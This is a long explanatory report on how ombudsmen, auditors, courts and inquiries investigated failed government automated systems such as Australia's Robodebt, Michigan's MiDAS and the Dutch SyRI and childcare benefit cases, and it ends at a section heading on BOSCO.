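# Who investigates when government AI systems fail

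## The systems, the investigators and what an inquiry needs

Governments use automated systems to find welfare overpayments, direct police patrols, match faces against watchlists and pick out military targets. Some of these systems have done serious harm. In Australia, officials running the Robodebt scheme between 2015 and 2019 demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients who did not owe it, and in the Netherlands the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. After such failures, ombudsmen, auditors, judges, members of parliament and special commissioners have the job of finding out what happened, who decided it and who will put it right.

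Investigators start at a disadvantage because the state runs the system and its officials hold the code, the data, the legal advice and the emails. Ministers often choose the reviewer, write the reviewer's instructions and pay for the review. The International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), the world body for national audit offices, acknowledged the difficulty in a declaration adopted in Lima in 1977. The declaration, now the first half of INTOSAI's *Lima Declaration, Mexico Declaration*, says that state institutions "cannot be absolutely independent" because they are part of the state. It calls instead for auditors to have as much independence as they need to do their job.

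### Four kinds of system

"Government AI system" here means any automated system, from fixed arithmetic to machine learning, that a state uses to score, match, flag or select people or targets. The material an investigator has to obtain depends on the kind of system.

Fixed-rule data matching is the simplest kind of system. A computer compares two sets of records and flags the differences, following rules that people wrote. A welfare agency might compare the income claimants reported with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Anyone who has the rules and one person's records can redo the calculation by hand.

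A risk-scoring model ranks people by their estimated likelihood of fraud or crime, so that officials can check those with the highest scores. Developers usually train it on old cases with known outcomes. If inspectors used to check one neighbourhood harder than another, the old files contain more fraud cases from that neighbourhood, and the scores repeat the pattern. Because a single decision cannot reveal this, investigators need the training data, the full set of scores and, ideally, some checks on people with low scores.

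Face-matching software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Police can use it to compare one traveller with one passport, or everyone on a street with a watchlist of thousands. An operator sets the threshold, which is how similar two lists must be to count as a match. Lowering it catches more of the people police want but also flags more innocent people. The error rate therefore depends on the threshold, the images and the length of the watchlist as well as on the software. An investigator needs the log of alerts, including those that officers dismissed.

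Target-recommendation systems combine satellite images, intercepted communications and other intelligence, and propose people or buildings to attack. A person normally approves the strike. After a mistaken strike, an investigator has to learn what that person saw, how long they looked and how old the data was. Nearly all of this information is in classified records.

Robodebt was a data-matching scheme whose central step was a division sum, and it used no machine learning. When the official report on the scheme appeared in July 2023, some commentators blamed artificial intelligence. Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, objected in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt needed more AI, not less* (2023) that the report had found no AI, only human decisions at scale. The European Commission makes a similar legal distinction. Under its *Commission Guidelines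 on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), software that only executes human-written rules is not an "AI system", while a fraud detector that learns from labelled transactions is.

There are still good reasons to include Robodebt. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the welfare law scholar Terry Carney (2026) also separates it from AI, classing it as automated decision-making because computers raised the overpayment notices without a human decision-maker. But the legal duties do not change with the technique. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (HTI, 2025) argued to the Australian government that administrative law applies to a decision whatever technology produced it. Robodebt's investigators also had to deal with the problem van den Hengel describes, that automation magnifies human decisions. And a narrow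 definition of AI would leave odd gaps, since the EU guidelines exclude some systems based on linear or logistic regression, a common way to build a risk score.

Blame is also a more pressing question when a system is simple, because its harms are easier to foresee. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) describes Robodebt's harms as entirely predictable because the algorithm was so basic. Although an investigator could find the flaw on paper in minutes, it took years to find out why officials kept using the algorithm.

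### How income averaging invents a debt

Australian law sets working-age benefits by the fortnight, and the more a claimant earns in a fortnight, the less benefit they get. Employers report earnings to the tax office as a total for the year, or for the part of it that the person worked. To check fortnightly benefits against these totals, Robodebt officials used income averaging, dividing a year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and treating the result as what the person had earned in each one.

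Suppose someone earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefit for the remaining 13, truthfully reporting no income each time. Averaging divides the year's earnings of A$13,000 by 26 and assigns A$500 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. If, for illustration, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, an income of A$500 cuts it by A$200 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the system calculates an overpayment of A$2,600, although the true overpayment is zero.

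The example assumes that the employer reported the whole year as the employment period. The agency often averaged earnings over whatever period the employer had reported, according to the official description reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). If the employer had reported the correct half-year, averaging would have put A$1,000 in each working fortnight and nothing in the rest, and no debt would have appeared. A false debt also arises when earnings vary within the reported period. People tend to claim benefits in fortnights when they earn less, so the error usually counts against them.

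Deanna Amato's case, which ended in the Federal Court, followed the example closely. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) gives the figures, which both sides accepted. Amato worked for a café, then began full-time study in early 2012 and received Austudy, a student benefit. Her employer reported earnings of A$24,811 for the full 366-day tax year. This averaged A$67.79 a day, or A$949.05 a fortnight, and on that basis the department raised a debt of A$2,924.28 and added a penalty. Its letters went to an address she had left in 2014. She learned of the debt from her accountant around January 2019, months after the government had taken her tax refund. After checking records from her employer and bank, officials put the overpayment at A$1.48.

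Her case was not unusual. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed departmental data on people who received benefits between 2010 and 2019. He reported on Austaxpolicy that, among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income across the year. The share was around 5% for those on the unemployment benefit and Austudy, and between 5% and 10% for those on parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight.

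### Who investigates

The first person to look is often a colleague of the official who made the decision. Internal review is quick and cheap, and the reviewer already has the files but answers to the same boss. The Lima Declaration accepts that internal auditors are necessarily subordinate to the head of their department. Amato's file shows what can go wrong. In early 2019 an official did a quality check on her debt, noticed that the department had counted a fortnight before her payments began, and cut the figure to A$2,504.42, but left the averaging in place. The department used its legal powers to ask the café and the bank for records only after she sued.

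An inspector general also works inside the executive and has a legal mandate. In the United States, federal inspectors general can subpoena documents and report to Congress as well as to the head of their agency. But the president can dismiss them, and the defence secretary can halt some Pentagon investigations on national security grounds.

Ombudsmen, audit offices and data protection authorities are permanent watchdogs outside the department. An ombudsman takes complaints about bad administration and can usually also open an own-motion investigation, without a complaint or a minister's request. The ombudsman usually issues a recommendation, which the department may refuse. An audit office examines whether public money was well spent, and can look at whole administrative systems as well as accounts. A data protection authority enforces privacy law. In the EU it can demand information, enter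 premises and order a public body to stop processing personal data, which makes it one of the few watchdogs that can shut a system down. It generally has no power over national security work.

Tribunals and courts can bind the government. A tribunal reviews one person's case and can replace the decision, while a court rules on whether the state acted lawfully. Both depend on somebody bringing a claim, and a tribunal member can cancel one debt while the department applies the same formula to the next claimant. To address this, the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that the agency flag tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance rulings of wider importance.

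The other main route is an inquiry, a temporary investigation of one failure. Its written mandate, called the terms of reference, sets its scope and deadline. In a parliamentary inquiry, politicians question ministers and officials in public, and the members usually divide by party. *Accountability and justice* (2022), the final report of an Australian inquiry by the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs, followed five interim reports. It includes a section on the deliberate withholding of information and a dissent by government senators, and its subtitle calls for a royal commission.

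A royal commission, which exists in Australia and several other Commonwealth countries, can demand documents and testimony, with penalties for refusal. The Robodebt Royal Commission issued 380 notices for information or documents. But the government decides whether to have a commission. The Letters Patent that appointed Commissioner Catherine Holmes also set her terms of reference, according to the Australian Government's *Robodebt Scheme* page. A commission cannot convict anyone. Holmes sent parts of her report to the federal police, the anti-corruption commission, the public service commissioner and a law society, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023).

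An anti-corruption body investigates named officials, often in private, and passes cases to prosecutors. It too can usually force people to answer. But the law often bars prosecutors from using those answers against the witness who gave them, so a hearing may bring out the truth without helping to secure a conviction.

Many bodies can investigate a scheme without any of them stopping it. Carney describes Robodebt as an almost total breakdown of the checks that tribunals, the ombudsman and others were meant to provide.

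### Four questions to ask of any review

Two international documents give a fair idea of what an investigator needs. The *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019), known as the Venice Principles, come from the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional matters. INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019) is the current edition of a document its members endorsed in 2007. An SAI, or supreme audit institution, is a national audit office. Both documents are about permanent bodies, but their requirements can be grouped into four questions that apply equally well to a temporary inquiry.

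A reviewer is independent if the body under investigation has no control over the reviewer's appointment or dismissal, or over what the reviewer investigates, writes and publishes. The Venice Commission would prefer parliament to elect the ombudsman by a qualified majority, for a single term of at least seven years and in any case longer than the term of whoever makes the appointment. The ombudsman should be removable only on grounds that the law lists in full, and no authority may give the ombudsman instructions. INTOSAI asks that auditors have long fixed terms, be appointed independently of the executive, choose freely what to audit and have no role in running the bodies they audit. It also accepts that, unless the law says otherwise, auditors examine how a government carries out its policy and not the policy itself. An auditor may therefore report that a debt scheme recovers little money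 without asking whether the state should pursue such debts.

A reviewer may need access to documents, witnesses, legal advice, code, data, logs and classified material. The Venice Principles are stronger on access than the Mexico Declaration. They call for an enforceable right to all relevant documents and databases, including confidential or legally privileged ones, as well as entry to buildings and the power to question officials. The Mexico Declaration calls for "timely, unfettered, direct, and free access" to the documents and information that auditors need. Neither text mentions code, models or logs. The Robodebt commission came closer when it recommended that agencies make business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny. A reviewer also needs people who can understand those rules and algorithms, and the Lima Declaration already allows auditors to bring in outside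 experts for skills they lack.

Investigators need protection from funders who could withdraw their money. The Venice Commission says an ombudsman should propose its own budget, which should not be cut during the year unless other state institutions also take cuts. INTOSAI says the executive should not control an audit office's funding, and that the office should be able to appeal directly to the legislature if the funding is too small. Temporary inquiries have no such protection. The Robodebt commission got its budget from the government whose departments it examined. The budget was about A$30 million, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

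Follow-up on an inquiry's findings includes publication, sanctions, compensation, changes in law and later checks. Under the Venice Principles, an ombudsman's reports are public and officials must answer recommendations within a reasonable time, though an agency can answer on time and still change nothing. Under the Mexico Declaration, auditors may publish a report once they have delivered it to the proper authority, and must then track whether anyone acted on it and tell the legislature. The Lima Declaration states that a government remains fully responsible for its acts whatever the auditors found, so it cannot use a favourable audit to avoid responsibility.

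These are ideals. INTOSAI states in the declaration itself that no audit office currently meets all of its detailed provisions.

### What counts as effective

An effective review establishes the facts, stops the harm, holds someone responsible or changes the rules. Few reviews do all four, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Amato's lawsuit stopped a harmful practice. In November 2019 the government conceded that averaging her income had been unlawful, as her lawyers reported in Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019), and announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. The two sides agreed on the court orders, so there was no trial at which ministers or officials had to explain what they had known. The royal commission did ask them, but it reported in July 2023, more than three and a half years after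 the practice had ended.

Sometimes the facts also come out without showing who was to blame. *Miscalculation*, Klapdor's briefing for the Australian Parliamentary Library, describes a separate unlawful method, income apportionment, in which officials spread earnings across neighbouring benefit fortnights. A change in how the agency assesses earnings ended the practice for income after December 2020, but the ombudsman made its unlawfulness public only in August 2023. The department estimates that the method could affect 5.3 million debts held by 2.9 million people, going back more than 30 years. Officials could not establish when or why it began. In August 2025 the government announced payments of up to A$600 for those affected, along with legislation to give "legal clarity" to the old practice.

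## Early reviews by ombudsmen and auditors, 2013–2017

Governments that automated their fraud checks in the 2010s mostly left oversight to existing ombudsmen and auditors, who could inspect files and publish findings and were commonly expected to catch bad systems. In Australia, officials kept raising averaged debts under Robodebt for more than two years after the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on it. Relying on existing watchdogs had seemed reasonable at the start of 2017, when complaints were increasing, journalists were reporting false debts, and the Ombudsman had opened an investigation. Catherine Holmes, the royal commissioner, later wrote that those months "had all the hallmarks of becoming a watershed moment" (quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*).

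Between 2013 and 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of parents suspected of childcare benefit fraud, and Michigan's Auditor General reviewed a computer system that accused unemployed people of fraud. Both found faults, but neither could order a remedy.

### What the Ombudsman asked

Two Australian departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. Human Services ran the scheme, and Social Services was responsible for social security law and policy. Both had early warnings in 2014. Social Services lawyers advised that a debt calculated from averaged annual income might not be consistent with the legislation, and Human Services found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. Both warnings are described in a summary of the royal commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

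A sharp rise in complaints about robodebt prompted the Ombudsman's office to act, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reconstructs what followed almost email by email. On 22 December 2016 an investigator asked Human Services for its briefings to the minister, and for details of what thought it had given to the accuracy of the debts, what risks it had assessed and whom it had consulted. On 6 January 2017 officials demonstrated the system to the Ombudsman's staff and said that the method of raising debts had not changed and that averaging was not new. Louise Macleod, the acting senior assistant ombudsman, noted that the department was to send her the legal provision that allowed averaging, so her office was already asking about legality in the first week of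 January.

On 11 January Macleod notified both departments and their ministers of an own-motion investigation. The following Sunday, Social Services officials shared the 2014 legal advice with each other to prepare for a meeting with her the next day. The royal commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary and the most senior official at that meeting, did not mention the advice. A Human Services official who attended told a colleague afterwards that the Ombudsman's staff planned to focus on how the scheme worked in practice and were comfortable with the policy.

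On the day of the meeting, Social Services also sought a new legal opinion. An official telephoned Anne Pulford, a department lawyer who had checked the 2014 advice. Pulford recalled the official conveying that the department needed some legal justification for using averaged income when it had no other information. That afternoon she emailed her supervisor that "we can make an argument to support the position". Two days later she received the written question, which asked whether averaging was lawful as a "last resort". On 24 January she answered yes, but noted that her advice was general and that she did not know what information the department was using.

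### A draft open to the department

The Ombudsman must give an agency a chance to respond before publishing criticism of it. Macleod involved Human Services much earlier than this rule required. On 30 January she sent officials an outline of the report with her first recommendations and invited comments. By that evening a manager had told colleagues that they had a great opportunity to "effectively co-write" it. He reasoned that the Ombudsman's staff were short of time, so they would often copy and paste whatever wording the department offered.

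One of his superiors wanted to take out "problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness, and objected to words like "improve" and "clarify" because they implied that something was wrong with the system. Another, the deputy secretary Malisa Golightly, wanted to challenge what she saw as factual errors and to keep the Ombudsman within its remit. A group of them worked on the department's comments into the early hours of 3 February. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) reports that Jason McNamara, a former senior official, admitted to the royal commission that he had been trying to influence the Ombudsman.

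Sharing a draft is not in itself a fault. Iain Anderson, who became Ombudsman in 2022, told the royal commission that his office still shares drafts and accepts tracked changes, since an agency often knows the technical facts better. In the same statement, Anderson (2023) said that the departments had pushed their case unusually hard and that the investigation had been very short for so large a subject. He did not know why it took only three months, when an own-motion investigation can take 12. The lack of time gave the Ombudsman's staff good reason to accept ready-made wording, and the department was counting on them to do so.

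### The 2014 advice

On 19 February Macleod asked Social Services for any legal advice it had received about averaging, "either in the past" or for this scheme. Pulford found the 2014 advice and told the officials preparing the reply that the request covered it. They argued that Macleod wanted only the January advice, because she had mentioned averaging as a last resort, which was the subject of that advice. Pulford's manager replied that the reason for a request could not narrow its plain words. The officials conceded on 22 February, and a draft reply the next morning included both the 2014 and the January advice.

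The draft that reached Wilson that afternoon contained only the 2017 advice. She replied "fine to go", and it went to Macleod within 15 minutes.

Macleod noticed the gap herself from a 2015 briefing to ministers, which was among the papers Human Services had given her in January. The briefing mentioned advice from Social Services that the scheme would need new legislation. She asked for that advice on 24 February. This time Social Services sent the 2014 text, on 1 March, combined in a new document with the 2017 opinion. In a covering explanation, the department told the Ombudsman why the two did not conflict.

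Officials made three misleading claims in the explanation. They said that Human Services had changed how it would use averaging after Social Services raised concerns in early 2015, that Social Services had then dropped its view that the law needed to change, and that the 2014 advice was about a different proposal from the one the government had carried out. Social Services did not send the instructions given to the lawyers in 2014, which would have shown that the last claim was false. The officials who drafted the explanation had little first-hand knowledge, and drew on an email that a colleague had written largely from memory after disposing of his notebooks. Wilson, who had dealt with the proposal since 2015, cleared the text after asking for one change, replacing "smoothing" with "apportioning".

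The commission concluded in 2026 that Wilson had knowingly misled the Ombudsman in both replies and that this was corrupt conduct. Anderson (2024), in *Inquiry into Oversight Legislation Amendment Bill 2024*, quotes the royal commission's description of the combined text: "as dishonest a document as the Commission has seen". Human Services had also withheld information. When lawyers for the royal commission showed Macleod emails about the scheme's possible illegality that she had never seen, she said the department had not taken part in good faith (The New Daily, 2023).

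Still, the deception was only partial, because the Ombudsman's office had the text of both the 2014 and 2017 advice from 1 March. It could see that the 2014 advice was against averaging and that the 2017 advice was hedged. It published its report 40 days later.

### The passage on legality

The Ombudsman's staff were not convinced by what Social Services had told them, and a draft of the report questioned whether averaging was lawful. Richard Glenn, acting Ombudsman from January to April 2017, decided what to publish. The final report, published on 10 April, listed several flaws in the scheme but omitted the passage on lawfulness.

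The Ombudsman said he was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made the decision. That qualification greatly weakened the finding, because when a recipient did not reply, the department often had only the annual total from the tax office. A debt then counted as accurate as long as the computer had divided that total correctly. The Ombudsman based his conclusion on an examination of the system's business rules. Checking a sample of debts against payslips would have tested whether recipients owed the money, and the Human Services analysis of 2014 had already shown what the result would be.

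Human Services had paused the system in January, and it resumed after the report appeared. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, used the report to defend the scheme. The report did not address whether the scheme was lawful, an omission that was easy to mistake for approval. Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission wrote in 2026 that the Ombudsman had determined the scheme was operating consistently with the legislation.

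In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks gave the main lecture at a national conference on administrative law. He argued that the debts had no proper legal basis, criticised the Ombudsman for not asking whether they did, and suggested that somebody take the matter to the Federal Court. Human Services had registered nine people to attend, and one of its lawyers emailed the chief counsel a running commentary on the lecture. Macleod was also on the programme. Before the conference, Golightly had asked whether a colleague should ring the Ombudsman's office and stress that more "negativity" would help nobody.

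The royal commission's 2023 report found that the 2017 investigation "did more harm than good" because it gave those who wanted the scheme to continue a defence against advocacy groups, the press and political opponents. The Canberra Times quotes that finding along with Glenn's explanation. He told the commission that he was not satisfied that he could make a declaration about the law on the material he had, so he chose not to comment. His team was worried but "couldn't land a crisp, contrary view".

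Holmes did not accept this. She counted at least seven reasons to doubt that averaging was lawful, and the critical one was that Glenn's own staff did not believe the department's legal advice. Glenn could have sought an opinion from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's law firm, or formally recommended that Human Services get outside advice. If he did neither, he could still have published the draft passage. Glenn conceded that he should have referred the department to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023).

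The legal scholar Matthew Groves partly defends Glenn. Groves (2025), in *The Ombudsman and Robodebt*, agrees that the office deserved strong criticism, but asks whether staying silent on the law was a mistake that an Ombudsman was entitled to make. This has some merit, since an ombudsman is not a court, and an office that relies on persuasion has good reason not to call a scheme unlawful and then turn out to be wrong. But the draft could have raised the question of legality without settling it. Groves's point is a much better defence of declining to rule on legality than of removing any mention of the doubt.

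Glenn's temporary position may also have mattered. He was a stand-in for about four months, far short of the long fixed term set out in the Venice Principles. No evidence shows that this made him cautious, but the office had no permanent head when it faced one of its hardest decisions.

### 232 Dutch families

In August 2017, four months after Glenn's report, the Dutch National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (roughly "fair play, not power play"), about 232 families who had used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. The benefits arm of the Dutch tax authority suspected fraud around the agency and stopped the families' childcare benefit in 2014.

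Van Zutphen found the treatment disproportionately harsh. Officials had stopped the payments before examining each family's case. They had asked parents for evidence, then rejected it without making clear what was missing. Parents who objected waited far longer than the law allowed for an answer, while the loss of the benefit pushed some of them into serious financial trouble.

A Dutch ombudsman judges whether officials behaved properly, and the letters, the dates and the parents' own accounts were enough to show that they had not, so the report did not depend on legal advice. Anderson explains that the section of Australia's Ombudsman Act on formal reports lets the Ombudsman report on action that is unreasonable, unjust or oppressive, as well as action that is against the law. Under Robodebt, people were asked for payslips from as long as five years earlier and were sent a debt if they could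 not produce them. Glenn could have condemned that without deciding whether averaging was legal.

Van Zutphen could not compel a remedy. Dutch public bodies must answer the ombudsman's questions, and their staff must appear if called, but he cannot cancel a decision or award damages. An authority may also decline his recommendations if it gives reasons. The tax authority acknowledged that it had handled objections too slowly and promised to do better. These families received compensation only after a government-appointed committee recommended it in late 2019.

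His report was also narrow, partly by choice. It covered one childminding agency, although the authority had treated the customers of many others similarly, and tens of thousands of parents were later recognised as victims. It also did not deal with the risk-scoring model that the authority had used since 2013 to choose which benefit applications to check. A fraud team had picked out the 232 families through their childminding agency, so a review that started from their complaints would not necessarily have led to the model.

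### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The system compared claimants' reports with employers' and, if they differed, sent the claimant an online questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. A claimant who did not answer within ten days, or whose answer the rules treated as incriminating, could receive a fraud finding that no official had reviewed. Many of the accused had stopped claiming benefits long before and no longer checked their online accounts.

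The consequences were heavier than under Robodebt. The agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the overpayment, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Lawyers for the claimants said that the agency spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, which produces false overpayments, as income averaging does.

Michigan's Auditor General, whom the legislature appoints, published two audits of the agency in early 2016. One dealt largely with controls over the system and its data. The other examined service to claimants and described unanswered telephone calls and fraud findings that mostly failed on appeal. The audits provided useful evidence, but they came after claimants had sued in federal court in April 2015 and the agency had stopped making fully automatic fraud findings that August.

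The commonly quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS came from the agency's own review of old cases, which it undertook under pressure from the lawsuit and members of Congress. By December 2016 it had reviewed 22,427 fraud findings made by the computer and reversed 20,965 of them. The rate is therefore the share of those findings that were reversed, not the share of all unemployment claims that MiDAS got wrong. A reversal meant only that the evidence did not support fraud, so some of these people may still have been overpaid.

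The agency's later, larger review produced a somewhat lower figure. By August 2017 it had covered 62,784 fraud findings from the same period.

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | about 85% |
| Computer with some staff involvement | 22,589 | about 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

These numbers are probably not too high, since the agency was counting its own mistakes and had no reason to exaggerate them. In the middle row, where a member of staff was involved, the error rate was roughly half as high, but more than four in ten findings were still wrong.

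### Powers that existed and powers that went unused

None of the three watchdogs could stop the system it was examining, which explains most of the outcome in Michigan. The auditor there found that claimants' appeals usually succeeded but could not reverse the cases of people who had never appealed, and the agency reopened those only when a lawsuit forced it to. In the Netherlands, van Zutphen got the facts about the 232 families right but then depended on the goodwill of the authority he had criticised.

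The Australian case is different because a lack of power was not the main problem. The Ombudsman could issue a formal notice demanding documents or answers, with penalties for refusing. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* notes that the office asked the departments for information but never issued a formal notice. The royal commission attributed this to the Ombudsman's staff assuming that public servants would follow their code of conduct and reply in good faith.

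Officials at Social Services understood the difference between an informal request and a formal notice. On 22 February, while they were still arguing over the 2014 advice, Pulford told them that the Ombudsman had made only an informal request. If the office sent a formal notice, she wrote, there would be "only very limited bases" for withholding anything. The office could also have entered the departments' premises and inspected the files itself. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond 'quiet criticism'* (2023), the office's passive approach left Robodebt's victims dependent on the courts.

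The Ombudsman did lack some powers. Unlike the national audit office, he had no clear right to search a department's computer systems, so his staff had to rely on officials to look for documents and hand them over. Public servants also had no specific legal duty to help him. Parliament filled both gaps in 2025, and Dreyfus (2025) presented the change as protection against a repeat of the scheme in *Action to stop Robodebt happening again*.

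It is hard to say how much these powers would have changed in 2017. A formal notice in February would probably have produced the 2014 advice a week or so sooner, and perhaps the instructions behind it, which would have disproved the claim that the advice concerned a different proposal. Direct access to the files might have turned up the analysis showing that nearly all averaged debts were wrong, which would have been very hard to leave out of a report. But Glenn already had two conflicting legal opinions and staff who did not believe the department, and extra search powers would not have obliged him to publish their doubts.

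In 2018 the office raised the legality of averaging with the departments for a second time. Officials answered that they were using the best available evidence and averaged only when recipients had not supplied their own. The department was still defending averaged debts when Deanna Amato challenged hers in the Federal Court in 2019.

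## Courts, journalists and the fight for disclosure, 2017–2025

Well before Deanna Amato went to the Federal Court, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then reviewed individual benefit decisions, had ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. Terry Carney, who worked at the tribunal for almost 40 years, made several of these rulings. According to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), he held that recipients did not have to produce payslips to avoid a debt, and that averaging was wrong both as evidence and as "simple mathematics".

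The tribunal had two tiers, and only the second routinely published its rulings. Carney told the royal commission that Human Services usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake but never appealed a ruling that a robodebt was unlawful. The rulings therefore stayed in the files of the tribunal, the department and the people who had won.

First-tier rulings set no binding precedent, so the department defied no order by continuing to average. But officials could have appealed if they thought Carney had misread the law, and otherwise they should have stopped. Holmes, the royal commissioner, found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning". An appeal would have made the cases public, and she concluded that not appealing had shielded Social Services from bad publicity, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Neglect may explain part of this.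 Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme, The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports.

### Settling before the hearing

The government conceded Amato's case just before the hearing, which was due in the first week of December 2019. It wrote to the Federal Court on Monday 25 November, and two days later the judge made the agreed orders. The government also gave up the 10% penalty, according to the Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. The orders described the conclusion that Amato owed a debt as "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", a phrase quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019). In administrative law, this means that the evidence could not logically support the decision.

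Amato had won completely, but by conceding, the government had avoided a reasoned judgment on averaging. Carney (2019) pointed out in *Robodebt failed its day in court, what now?* that the concession came three years after legal experts had explained what was wrong with the scheme.

Eight days before the Amato orders, the law firm Gordon Legal had filed a much larger case, a class action for some 648,000 people. They claimed that the government had unjustly enriched itself and had been negligent. They later sought exemplary damages, which punish a defendant, alleging that the government had known it was acting unlawfully. A trial of that claim would have examined what officials knew and when.

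The parties to the Robodebt class action settled in late 2020, and Justice Bernard Murphy approved the terms on 11 June 2021. The government paid A$112 million, which covered interest and legal costs. It also promised not to pursue invalid debts and consented to declarations that some of its decisions were not validly made (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). It did not admit liability (Doraisamy 2021, *Robodebt class action settlement approved*). Almost a third of the group received no payment (Williams, McEwan and Carter 2021, *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*).

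The refunds were worth far more than the settlement. The government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million. After the class action began, it repaid that money and cancelled the remaining debts.

The settlement might have been final if the royal commission had not published thousands of documents in 2022 and 2023. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that many of them had not been disclosed in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit hands over relevant documents. In September 2024 two members of the group used this evidence to seek an appeal against the 2021 approval, wanting to bring a new claim of misfeasance in public office. They would have had to prove that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was,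 and that they knew of or disregarded the likely harm.

The appeal court had set aside four days in August 2025 for the case, but in July the parties went to mediation and settled again. Justice Jonathan Beach approved the agreement in June 2026. On top of the original A$112 million, the government must pay up to A$548.5 million, made up of A$475 million for compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. People who had money taken from them can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or have their losses assessed individually. Relatives and partners who developed a psychiatric illness after a death that a robodebt contributed to can claim for the first time.

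The new settlement is nearly five times the size of the old one, and the main change was that claimants had more evidence. In 2020 they had negotiated without seeing much of what the government held. They still had good reasons to settle in 2025, because misfeasance is hard to prove and, even under the agreement, the last payments are not expected until July 2028.

Beach called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" and thought the government would have struggled to deny responsibility for its officials' actions. But he was approving a settlement that both sides wanted, and he took much of his account from the royal commission's report. He wrote that a trial would have depended largely on the state of mind of individual public servants. The claimants had accused five senior officials of misfeasance. Because the case settled, he did not have to decide whether any of them had committed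 it.

### The risk model that judges could not see

A Dutch court ruled on SyRI (System Risk Indication) after hearing both sides, although the government never let the judges see how the system worked. SyRI allowed municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other public bodies to pool their records to look for fraud. The law permitted them to link 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, education, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance.

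An intermediary replaced people's names with codes, linked the files and ran them through a risk model. It then decoded the records the model flagged and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided which people to report to the participating agencies as worth investigating. Nobody had to tell those people that they had been reported.

Seven parties, led by the Dutch lawyers' committee for human rights, NJCM, sued the state over SyRI. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned the judges in a written brief that the system threatened the rights of the poorest in particular, according to ASIL, the American Society of International Law. The claimants argued that SyRI used self-learning techniques to profile whole neighbourhoods. The state replied that SyRI only compared data against set indicators, but refused to disclose the indicators or the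 model, saying that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. Without that information, the judges could not tell who was right. A case summary from the University of Antwerp calls SyRI a machine-learning system, but the court left the question open.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A state may interfere with it only under a law, for a legitimate aim, and no more than is necessary in a democratic society, so the benefit has to justify the intrusion. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. They could not accept that the other conditions were met, because without the indicators nobody could check whether a person's data had any sensible connection to fraud. They also worried that the state had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods. The model might have been treating low income or a migrant background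 as a sign of fraud, and the state had given the judges nothing that could rule this out.

On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). It declared that the legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, had faced a similar lack of information in 2017 and said nothing about whether Robodebt was legal. The court in The Hague held the missing information against the state, which had created the gap and had to justify its interference with a right. An ombudsman has no equivalent rule about the burden of proof.

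The Dutch judgment stopped the system but did not show how the model scored people or how many people it wrongly flagged.

### Seven years for BOSCO's source code

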